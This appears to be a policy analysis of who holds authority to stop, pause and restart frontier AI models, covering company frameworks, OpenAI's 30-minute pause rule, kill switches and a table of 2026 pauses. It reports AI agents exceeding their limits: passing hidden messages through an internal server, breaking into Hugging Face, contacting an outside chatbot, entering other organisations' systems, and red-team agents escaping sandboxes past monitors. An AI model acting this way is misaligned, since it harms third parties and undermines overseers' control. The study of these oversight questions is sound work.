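At Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, a model needs someone's approval before release, so it is held back if no one acts. Once customers have access, the model normally stays available until someone withdraws it, so inaction lets any danger continue.

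Job titles and committees can also obscure who makes a decision. At Microsoft, an executive officer may delegate the decision, so the person who approves a release could be much less senior than the framework suggests. At G42, four officers share the responsibility, which may add expertise but makes it harder to establish later who was responsible for a mistake.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, compared such documents more systematically, scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, which suggests that in some areas even the leaders had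 little to copy from one another. The frameworks often left it unclear who makes the final decision and who can veto it.

The scores measure what companies have published, so a developer with a clear but confidential emergency plan could score badly, and one with an impressive document that nobody follows could score well. Publishing still matters because outsiders cannot hold a company to a confidential rule, and an employee who has never seen the rule may not know that it permits them to act.

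### What employees can do

Few of these arrangements give ordinary employees the right to stop anything. Employees can report a problem, and the companies have promised to protect those who do. Toyota's assembly workers have a stronger right, because they can halt production before explaining why.

Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, any employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework or a problem with how the company applies it. The company promises to investigate reports and correct confirmed breaches. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which helps them notice when management has overruled the group. OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information from these summaries.

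Anthropic revised its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 and published the new version in March. The revision added ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is useful because someone who is unsure may not want to make an accusation. Under earlier versions of the RSP, staff could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer's conduct could go to the board.

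California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic danger. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and generally share such reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

A quarterly report can reveal a pattern of ignored warnings, but it is too slow for an incident that unfolds over a weekend. A report of such an incident helps only if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it.

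### A test for claims of control

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to check whether a company's claim that somebody can stop a model means anything. An adequate answer must contain four things:

- a named individual who owns the decision, since a committee or job title is not enough;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can verify, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
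- a stop that the company has used or has tested under independent observation, or an honest admission that it has done neither.

The following table applies the test to the two companies with the most detailed public records.

| | OpenAI's management | OpenAI's board committee | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Only a title: the chief executive or a designee | Kolter, as chair, although the authority belongs to the committee | Only titles: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
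| Date | 15 April 2025 | 27 October 2025, when the memorandum was concluded | 26 May 2026 for the latest version of the RSP |
| Number | None in the framework | Two formal requests for delay, from Kolter's testimony | No count of challenged or changed decisions in the RSP's public log |
| Stop used or tested | Used in August 2026, when the company restricted Astra and paused some work on it | Used, according to Kolter, but without published details | None recorded in the log |

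OpenAI's committee comes closest to meeting the requirements, mainly because its chair testified in a court case. The blank entries for Anthropic are weaker evidence than they may appear, since a log of policy changes is not the most likely place to find a record of halted models. All three arrangements have a date, the easiest requirement to meet.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against scoring a company by its number of stops, because it might stop often either because its supervisors are alert or because its earlier checks are poor. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative. By that measure, the many delays that followed the committee's requests for information may be better evidence of its influence than its two formal interventions. But Kolter didn't say how many delays there were, so nobody outside OpenAI can track whether the committee is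 becoming more or less effective.

The demand for a named person is the most contentious part of the test. A person who expects public blame for any accident may refuse to approve anything, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge both the outcome and how the person decided, including whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. They would also keep objectors' names out of public records so that junior employees could object without being punished.

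Their first practical step is a "governance map", a public list of who holds each power, who can override that person, and who must be told about an override. A company could publish one without revealing anything about its technology or slowing its work. The map would show employees and directors where a safety officer's authority ends, though it would not give a weak officer more power.

### Whether the chief executive should decide

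One argument for leaving the final decision with the chief executive is speed. A committee may need days to meet, read the evidence and agree, whereas one person can act within minutes. The chief executive also knows more than a part-time director about the security risks, the state of the safeguards and the consequences for customers. And when one person decides, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want named owners partly for the same reason, to prevent responsibility from being lost in committees.

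The argument from speed depends on whether a training run continues while the committee deliberates. Suppose, using invented figures, that the committee needs 24 hours, that suspending the run costs $10,000 an hour, and that continuing it would cause an expected $50,000 of harm an hour. Letting the run continue during the discussion would cause $1.2 million in expected harm, while stopping it first would cost $240,000 in idle equipment. A slow committee is therefore much less of a problem if somebody else can impose a temporary stop. Speed is a strong reason to let the chief executive halt a model alone, but a weaker reason to let the chief executive release one alone, because a release can usually wait a few days.

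A rule that always favours stopping a model would sometimes cause harm. A delayed release may postpone a security update that customers urgently need, and withdrawing a model can endanger people who depend on it. Whoever imposes a temporary stop therefore also needs the power to limit it to particular users or functions.

The argument that directors know too little to hold a veto is partly circular. McCauley's testimony suggests that they know less than the chief executive because the company controls what they see. Regular briefings and independent staff would narrow the gap but not close it, and a committee without technical expertise could still block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. This is a reason to appoint qualified members and support them before relying on their veto.

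A decision-maker is accountable only if somebody can impose consequences on them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, for reasons that did not concern a specific model, but he was reinstated within a week. A chief executive whom the board cannot realistically dismiss is not very accountable, even if everyone knows who made the decision. The chief executive also answers for the company's revenue, and so has a financial reason to avoid delays, as does the manager who pays for idle chips.

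A company could keep the advantages of a single decision-maker by requiring the chief executive's signature for a release while letting an independent committee withhold consent. The chief executive would remain responsible for every approval and could still stop a model without asking anyone. OpenAI's arrangement resembles this on paper, but whether it works this way in practice depends on the unpublished contract that defines the committee's approval right and on whether the committee learns of dangerous work early enough to refuse.

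## Who can stop a running system within minutes

The right to withhold approval works well for a release, which can wait, but it is much less useful against an AI agent that is already doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, management and board committee all need time to read and discuss the evidence, and the agent keeps running in the meantime.

Alternatively, a company can decide in advance what counts as an emergency, and either authorise on-call staff to stop the activity or have an automatic monitor stop it. A committee can still write the rule and review how people applied it, but it doesn't have to meet during the emergency. Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control requires that people can intervene in time to change the outcome. By that definition, a committee with full legal authority over a model may have no control over an incident that unfolds faster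 than it can act.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI published a rule for when its teams should pause a running system on 18 August 2026, a few weeks after it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the model uses tools. For Astra, it covers all work with tools.

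The rule reverses the usual default, under which an activity continues until somebody with authority is convinced that it is dangerous. If the responders argue for half an hour without a conclusion, they have not shown that the alert is false, so they should pause the activity. But a person still has to carry out the pause, so the activity continues if all three teams sleep through the page.

The half-hour is only part of the delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring first detecting something concerning, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone meets the target. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the July break-in. If that is right, an hour would have been fast enough, but the company made the estimate knowing what to look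 for.

OpenAI sets a deadline but does not specify whether one team can pause the activity alone, or whose view prevails if the teams disagree. If any team can act over the others' objections, a worried security engineer can stop the run, but if all three must agree, the research team can block the pause, and it may badly want the run to finish. OpenAI also mentions no consequence for a team that misses the deadline.

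On 26 August, OpenAI described the rule again in slightly weaker terms, saying that responders had to "establish" that an alert was false, without the word "conclusively". The company added that it was working on clearer rules about which teams must respond and who can stop a run, which suggests that the existing rules were not entirely clear. Both descriptions appeared in blog posts, and the first called the procedure the "current implementation", so OpenAI could presumably change it without revising the Preparedness Framework.

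### How the rule changes the threshold for a pause

In the earlier example, a pause cost $200,000 and the possible harm was $50 million, so pausing was worthwhile above a 0.4% probability of harm, but the manager would wait until it reached 8%. Under the 30-minute rule, the decision depends on a standard of proof instead of the manager's threshold. If responders call an alert false once they are 99% sure, they will pause whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. At 2%, they would stop a run that the manager would have let continue.

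Much depends on how responders interpret "conclusively", and OpenAI doesn't define it as a percentage. Responders who insist on being 99.9% sure will pause the system whenever the chance of a problem is above 0.1%, which is more cautious than the example's figures justify.

The rule also makes it harder to avoid a pause by underestimating the danger, because someone has to produce evidence that the alert is false. Without the rule, a manager could call the danger improbable, and nobody would be likely to prove otherwise in the middle of the night. Responders who are responsible for the research schedule may still accept weak evidence, so the rule reduces the effect of their incentive to avoid a pause but doesn't remove it.

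One questionable feature is that the activity continues during the check. Suppose that idle chips cost $10,000 an hour, so that stopping for half an hour costs $5,000, and that a real incident would do 2% of its $50 million damage in that time. Stopping immediately is then better whenever

p > $5,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.5%.

On these invented figures, a company that expects more than 0.5% of its most serious alerts to be real should pause first and investigate afterwards. If restarting adds $50,000 to the cost of each interruption, that threshold rises to 5.5%. Cheaper restarts therefore make it more reasonable to let a junior employee or a machine stop a run.

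### When false alarms are common

The more false alarms a monitor raises, the less likely any one alarm is to be real. Suppose each pause costs $200,000, and a monitor raises 100 alarms, of which one is real. Pausing every time costs $20 million and averts $50 million of harm. If the monitor raises 1,000 alarms to catch the same incident, pausing every time costs $200 million, four times the harm it averts.

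The half-hour check can make the second monitor affordable. If responders clear nine of every ten false alarms in time, about 100 pauses remain, and the cost falls back to roughly $20 million. This is the best argument I know of for having people review an alarm before the system is stopped.

 

The drawback is that responders must examine 1,000 alarms, nearly all of them false. O'Brien and colleagues' warning about staff who stop treating alarms as emergencies applies fully here. If tired responders wrongly dismiss one real alarm in five, the expected benefit falls from $50 million to $40 million. If they dismiss three in five, the benefit only just covers the cost of the pauses.

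The rule could erode in this way without any change to its text. A team that has cleared forty similar alerts may begin to clear new ones because they look the same. Management may ask engineers to give fewer cases the highest priority, which would avoid needless pauses but also remove doubtful cases from the rule. OpenAI's August posts give no figures for how many highest-priority alerts the company receives, how many are false or how many lead to a pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether either is happening.

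### The run of 20 September

A month after OpenAI published the rule, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began examining it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours.

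OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Somebody eventually stopped the run by hand.

It is unclear whether the 30-minute rule applied. If the alert had the highest priority, the pause was due about 45 minutes after the contact and came roughly two hours late. But Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found similar cases, and the monitoring system had not given all of them the severity the company expected. If the system underrated this alert too, the 30-minute deadline may not have applied.

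In either case, the delay came mostly after detection. The confusion points to a weakness of combining an automatic stop with a human one. A reviewer who believes that dangerous runs stop automatically may infer that a run is safe because it is still going. One remedy would be to have reviewers stop any run that should have stopped automatically before investigating why it didn't. After the incident, OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening.

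### Automatic and human triggers

OpenAI wants to rely less on people in the worst cases. In its post of 26 August, it gave its end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but did not set a date or define "severe". It also answered questions from two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter that Casar (2026) dates to 31 August. A bill on government-ordered shutdowns was pending in the House at the time. In the letter, OpenAI described engineers' work on "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). This commits OpenAI to less than a shutdown procedure would, because a company can have the means to stop a model automatically without a rule about when to use it.

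In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system that can stop research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction from a person or a monitor, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) and other news reports. The 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives, so a faster stop would not have resolved the confusion in September. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to stops, and it has published no independent measurements of how well the system works. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Without such figures, outsiders cannot judge how far use or testing has proven OpenAI's system.

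An automatic trigger works at night, is unaffected by research schedules, and applies the same standard to the five-hundredth alarm as to the first. Its main weakness is that it can respond only to the kinds of danger its designers provided for, while people can also act on problems for which nobody has written a trigger. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that existing tests had not captured.

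People still have considerable discretion over automated stops. They set the level at which the monitor acts, and anyone allowed to disconnect it before a test can prevent every stop it might have triggered. Casar complained on 2 September that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were offline during some earlier tests.

For research work, there is a fairly strong case for letting a machine stop the activity and having a person review the stop. A false alarm causes some idle time, while a missed one may lead to irreparable harm. The case is weaker for a product that customers depend on, because a sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous. A milder automatic measure makes more sense there, like the one in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario that kept essential users connected.

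### Circuit breakers and the andon cord

Stock exchanges have gone furthest in removing discretion. A circuit breaker set at 7% suspends trading after a fall of that size, whether the cause is a war, a rumour or a typing error. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that people write the rule while they are calm, so that nobody has to make the decision during a panic.

Circuit breakers are an imperfect comparison for AI, mainly because a price is a public number that all traders can check, while an alert about a probable security violation is an interpretation that a reviewer may reasonably dispute. Fixed levels therefore work best for things a developer can count, such as the share of answers that customers reject. A circuit breaker also stops every trader on the exchange at once, whereas a developer stops only its own work and can raise its own threshold if the stops become expensive. Halting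 an agent does not undo what it has already done on somebody else's computers.

Toyota's assembly-line cord, known as the andon cord, relies entirely on discretion. Any worker may pull it without being punished, so the person closest to the fault decides whether to stop. That worker has almost nothing to lose by stopping, so under the formula for the pause, they will act even when the probability of harm is very low. This arrangement is sensible where needless stops are cheap, but it would be harder to sustain if every pull cost $200,000.

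A factory worker can often see the faulty part, while an engineer may see no sign of trouble in a training run until a monitor raises an alert. People who have permission to act also don't always act, as the riders who passed the man on the escalator in Somerville showed. OpenAI's rule handles this better than the cord does because it gives particular teams a duty and a deadline.

Neither of the August posts promises to protect staff who pause a run over an alert that turns out to be false, and an engineer whose mistake has cost the company $200,000 may hesitate next time. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also want the person who objects to have pay and promotion that do not depend on the work going ahead. Members of the research team might not meet that condition.

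### Other developers

It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta has a comparable rule that sets a deadline and makes stopping the default. Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks include release procedures, and Anthropic has a general freedom to pause development, but neither would determine who may halt a running system at night.

Anthropic's published rules forbid its models from resisting shutdown, and Microsoft proposed a similar rule for its own models in September 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such rules govern the models' behavior but don't specify who can shut them down or who decides to do so.

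Any of these companies may have a confidential procedure for on-call staff. They have reason to keep parts of it secret, since an attacker could benefit from knowing exactly which alerts lead to a stop, but publishing the deadline and the role of the person in charge would reveal very little. It is also hard to judge how often Anthropic has needed a fast stop. In August, members of Congress asked the company how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits. Its reply did not answer the question, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

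## What a pause covers, how long it lasts and who ends it

After stopping one system, a company has to decide how much related work to stop, for how long, and what must change before the work resumes. A framework or an announcement can leave any of these questions open.

Pauses vary widely in scope. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a single session if the model appears to be getting round a user's instruction, according to IT Brief UK. In September 2026, the company halted most work on its most capable models.

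A company can fix the length of a pause in advance, but the pause may then end before anyone has repaired the fault. A restart condition instead ties the end of the pause to a result, such as a successful security test. Somebody still has to judge whether the result is good enough, and that person has as much power over the pause as whoever ordered it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a condition for restarting after a pause but no time limit. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing a model, even if the company never plans to release it. Anthropic's general freedom to pause development leaves open what a pause covers, how long it lasts and who ends it.

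### The stops of 2026

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, in one of the year's first known stops. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the freeze lasted roughly a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairs, which was an unusually clear restart condition. The freeze applied to changes in the environments and not necessarily to training itself.

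In June, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers in response to a directive that the US Commerce Department issued under its export control powers. Anthropic received the directive three days after releasing Fable 5 on 9 June, according to the accounting firm EisnerAmper. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

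The Commerce Department also ended the suspension. In a message reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June, 18 days after the directive, that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. It is unclear what the department required before lifting them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. If the department had required perfect resistance, the suspension might never have ended.

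OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. On 23 July, the first day of the search, staff found signs that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and the company stopped all such evaluations that day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had entered the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. Anthropic therefore took at least twelve weeks to notice the earliest cases.

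Anthropic resumed its internal evaluations after a brief pause. External evaluations stayed paused for "several weeks", Reuters reported on 31 August, the day the company announced that they had restarted. Before they restarted, Anthropic asked the outside testers to commit to new practices, including checking before every evaluation that the test environment was sealed off from the internet.

The company had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

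Two delayed releases are harder to assess because it is unclear who made either decision or what would allow the releases to go ahead. On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

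The table covers these cases, three further stops at OpenAI, and the company's restrictions on Astra.

| Stop | Who noticed the problem | Who decided | Written trigger | What stopped, and for how long | Who allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training environments, April | Anthropic | Anthropic | None cited | Changes to the environments, for about a month | Anthropic, after repairs and a new review |
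| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | Commerce Department | No published threshold; the department used export control powers | All customer access, for 18 days | Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's long-running model, by July | OpenAI, during internal use | OpenAI | None cited | Internal access, for an undisclosed period | OpenAI, which restored limited access first |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, July and August | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | OpenAI | None cited | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | OpenAI, case by case for some of the work |
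| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, from 23 July | Anthropic, in old test records | Anthropic | None cited | Internal evaluations briefly; external ones for several weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, summer | Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic | None cited | Training in these environments, for several weeks or longer | Anthropic |
| Work on Astra, from 7 August | OpenAI, in internal tests | OpenAI | Nearly: OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Work below the new security standard, for varying periods | OpenAI, case by case |
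| Meta's Muse model, by September | Undisclosed | Meta | None known | A release, for an undisclosed period | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | OpenAI's monitoring system | OpenAI | A failed assumption in a safety case | Training, evaluation and use with tools, for 6 to 11 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI, in internal tests | OpenAI | None known | The planned October release, with no new date | Nobody yet |

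In nine of the ten cases, the developer decided to stop. Where work later resumed in these nine cases, the developer also decided when. The public record names only the company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, as the decision-maker, so it rarely shows whether the person who wanted the work to continue also approved the restart.

### The Hugging Face incident and a restart that came too soon

The Hugging Face incident shows how a company can stop its work, fix something and restart before it understands what went wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI began training new research models that it did not intend to release. The AI agents running on these models were supposed to work separately and mostly without internet access, but they found ways to use an internal server to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

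An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the server's failure in early July did not recognize the significance of the messages. Their repair of the server incidentally erased the messages. But by 8 July, testing had resumed, and the agents had found a new way to communicate and were back online. They broke into Hugging Face days later.

The implicit condition for ending the early July stop was that the server be repaired and made more secure. OpenAI met this condition, but it addressed only the damage, not the behaviour that had caused it. Someone who knew about the May observations might have asked whether the agents would do the same thing again. Those with the authority to restart need enough information to judge the danger, and here that information seems to have been in another part of the company.

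Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluation. They linked the agents to the break-in the next day, about seven weeks after the first observations. The company has since acknowledged that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly gives a similar account of the delay between May and July.

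OpenAI then stopped much more than the evaluation. It quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

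The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while smaller runs continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August. That was 39 days after staff linked the agents to the break-in, though it is unclear exactly when the hold began.

These measures had three different durations, and only one was the "two-week pause" reported in much of the coverage. Restarting case by case lets a harmless experiment resume without waiting for the most dangerous one, but it requires many separate judgements. OpenAI has not disclosed who made those judgements or how many workloads failed the review. On 26 August it promised clearer rules about who can "approve restarting" a run. If those rules name someone who was not involved in the original experiment, staff could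 be less likely to restart work just because their project needs the results.

### The September pause and its restart condition

OpenAI's pause in September had a better restart condition. The company's safety case assumed that the model in the 20 September run could not reach the live internet. After an agent contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI could no longer rely on that argument for similar work.

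OpenAI therefore paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model. The pause would last until staff had confirmed that they had closed the gap and had run further security tests. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had contacted the chatbot, even though training had correctly penalised the model for doing so.

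OpenAI did not list the "most capable" models, so the scope of the pause was still open to interpretation. Condon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company had decided to "halt development", which sounds broader than the pause OpenAI described.

In the security tests, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings, moving between systems and reaching the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said the agents had not found an easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors.

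The additional tests made the restart depend on an active search for similar problems. If OpenAI had required only a repair of the original gap, it could have restarted with the other weaknesses still in place, much as it had in July. Such testing can never establish that no flaws remain, so someone has to decide when the agents have tried hard enough, and OpenAI made that decision itself.

The stated length of the pause, 11 days, is probably a maximum. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day of the incident, but OpenAI has said that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for as little as six days.

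The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders could not have objected to the decision or checked the evidence before it took effect. On 22 October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had disclosed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

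In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. If the system itself fails, it blocks all requests to frontier research models until the service is working again, The Insider reports. A technical fault therefore now pauses work instead of letting it continue unsupervised. It remains unclear who may restart a job that the system has deliberately stopped.

### Where the computing power went

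OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August and later published figures on how its use of computing power changed, a rare measurement of a safety restriction's effect. In the week after the restriction, the computing time allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

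The two percentages look inconsistent only because they refer to different starting amounts. Let s be the share of computing time that Astra-class models used before the restriction. The increase for other models equalled 85% of the decrease for Astra, so

0.172 × (1 − s) = 0.85 × 0.592 × s.

This gives s ≈ 0.25, meaning that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing time in the analysis. For every 100 hours used originally, Astra-class use fell from about 25 hours to 10, while use of other models rose from about 75 hours to 87. The total fell by only about 2%.

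The total hardly moved because the restriction applied to a class of models, not to the chips. OpenAI had plenty of other work for chips that could no longer run Astra. The company itself concluded that computing power remains valuable under new controls and moves to other uses.

This makes a narrow pause cheaper than the one in the night alarm example, where all the chips stood idle. If 85% of them could do equally valuable work elsewhere, the cost of the pause would fall from $200,000 to $30,000, and the threshold for pausing would fall from 0.4% to 0.06%. The actual saving would be smaller, since staff presumably gave the chips to Astra because they considered that work more valuable.

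The figures are weaker evidence on whether the restriction slowed OpenAI's progress. A company can use as much computing power as before and still lose time if its most important experiments have to wait. OpenAI reported substantial delays to frontier research, and moving chips to an older model doesn't necessarily make up for them. But the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Research continued, but nobody outside the company knows how much sooner Astra would have been ready without the restriction.

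OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after 20 July, so part of the increase for other models could have come from that work resuming at about the same time. One week is too short to separate the two effects. The figures cover only the workloads that OpenAI chose to analyse, and they do not show how much of the reassigned computing power went to safety research or to training a future model.

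Whether the shift of computing power is a problem depends on the purpose of the pause. If OpenAI wanted to keep a potentially dangerous model out of insecure environments, it could succeed even if every chip stayed in use. Slowing AI development as a whole would require a much broader pause, perhaps one that limits total computing power, and anyone seeking it would have to consider whether rivals would use the time to catch up.

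OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers share safety standards. He wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The August restriction made one model harder to use, but it may not have achieved the kind of slowdown he describes.

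### Planned triggers and improvised stops

Of the ten stops in the table, only the restrictions on Astra followed closely from a threshold in a published framework, and even then OpenAI acted before making any formal finding. The September pause is a partial second case. OpenAI had expected the affected run to stop automatically, which implies that it had a rule for that run, and the assumption that failed was part of the safety case. But there is no public evidence that a rule required OpenAI to extend the pause to its other models.

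The remaining eight appear to have been improvised, at least in the sense that nobody has pointed to a published trigger. Three followed incidents in which agents exceeded their authorised limits on the internet. Frameworks mostly define danger by a model's capabilities, but these incidents concerned how models behaved during training or testing, when the developer was supposed to contain them. A capability threshold would not necessarily have caught the incidents. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn" it of such severe misbehaviour.

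A trigger based on events would have been easy to write. It could require a company to stop all similar evaluations whenever a model gains unauthorised internet access, and to resume only after finding out how the model did it. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to stop the tests after the observations of late May. The company's 30-minute rule partly does this, but it covers only the initial pause and not the conditions for restarting.

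Improvising also has advantages. No one could have written a precise trigger for the unforeseen failures of OpenAI's long-running model, and OpenAI used those failures to design new tests and monitoring before it restored limited access. A rigid rule might stop too much, including the safety research needed to fix the problem. OpenAI avoided this in August by moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first.

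Outsiders can't easily tell how much planning lay behind the stops. OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the summer and has said it is strengthening that plan. The plan may contain triggers that the company followed in July but never mentioned, or triggers that it failed to follow, which would be a more serious failure than having none. Both possibilities will continue to fit the known facts unless OpenAI publishes the relevant parts of the plan.

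Some of the evidence does not depend on the companies. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the break-in itself, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident involving Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August. METR and Redwood Research examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. These accounts make it very likely that the incidents happened broadly as described, but they provide much less evidence about who decided to stop the work and why.

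The companies also choose when to disclose a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's position on 19 August was that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Some of Anthropic's higher-risk training environments were evidently paused at the time, since they had still not restarted at the end of the month. Anthropic could fairly argue that its pause was narrower, but it disclosed the pause only on 31 August, in a post that also gave the first detailed account of the April freeze, more than three months after that freeze ended. Nolan (2026) then described Anthropic in Fortune as the second leading laboratory to disclose such a step.

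The table probably omits stops that developers never announced. It certainly omits cases where someone noticed a warning and the company carried on, unless a later incident revealed them, as happened with the observations of late May. The share of known stops that were planned, one or two in ten, is therefore a poor estimate of how often written triggers work. A better estimate would require developers to record every serious alert, including those that did not lead to a pause, with the rule that applied and the names of the people who decided to stop, continue or restart. An outside reviewer could check these records without publishing the technical details.

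## What outside evaluators and auditors can see, publish and stop

Outsiders already examine some of the developers' models and records, mostly on terms the developers set. An outsider's power over a developer can take five forms, from weakest to strongest: asking questions, inspecting models and documents, publishing findings, advising decision-makers, and blocking a decision. The members of Congress who questioned Anthropic about its models' unauthorised actions could only ask, and the company replied without answering the question.

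The ranking is approximate, because a critical public report can achieve more than confidential advice that management ignores, but only the power to block is a veto. In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had described who outside the company can stop anything. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI announced for their evaluators that autumn did not include a veto.

### Testing before release

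In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes among its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The two institutes are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, respectively. Assessors of OpenAI's o3 model received early versions as well as release candidates, which left some time to act on their findings. OpenAI reported these findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant", so the company chose much of what the public read.

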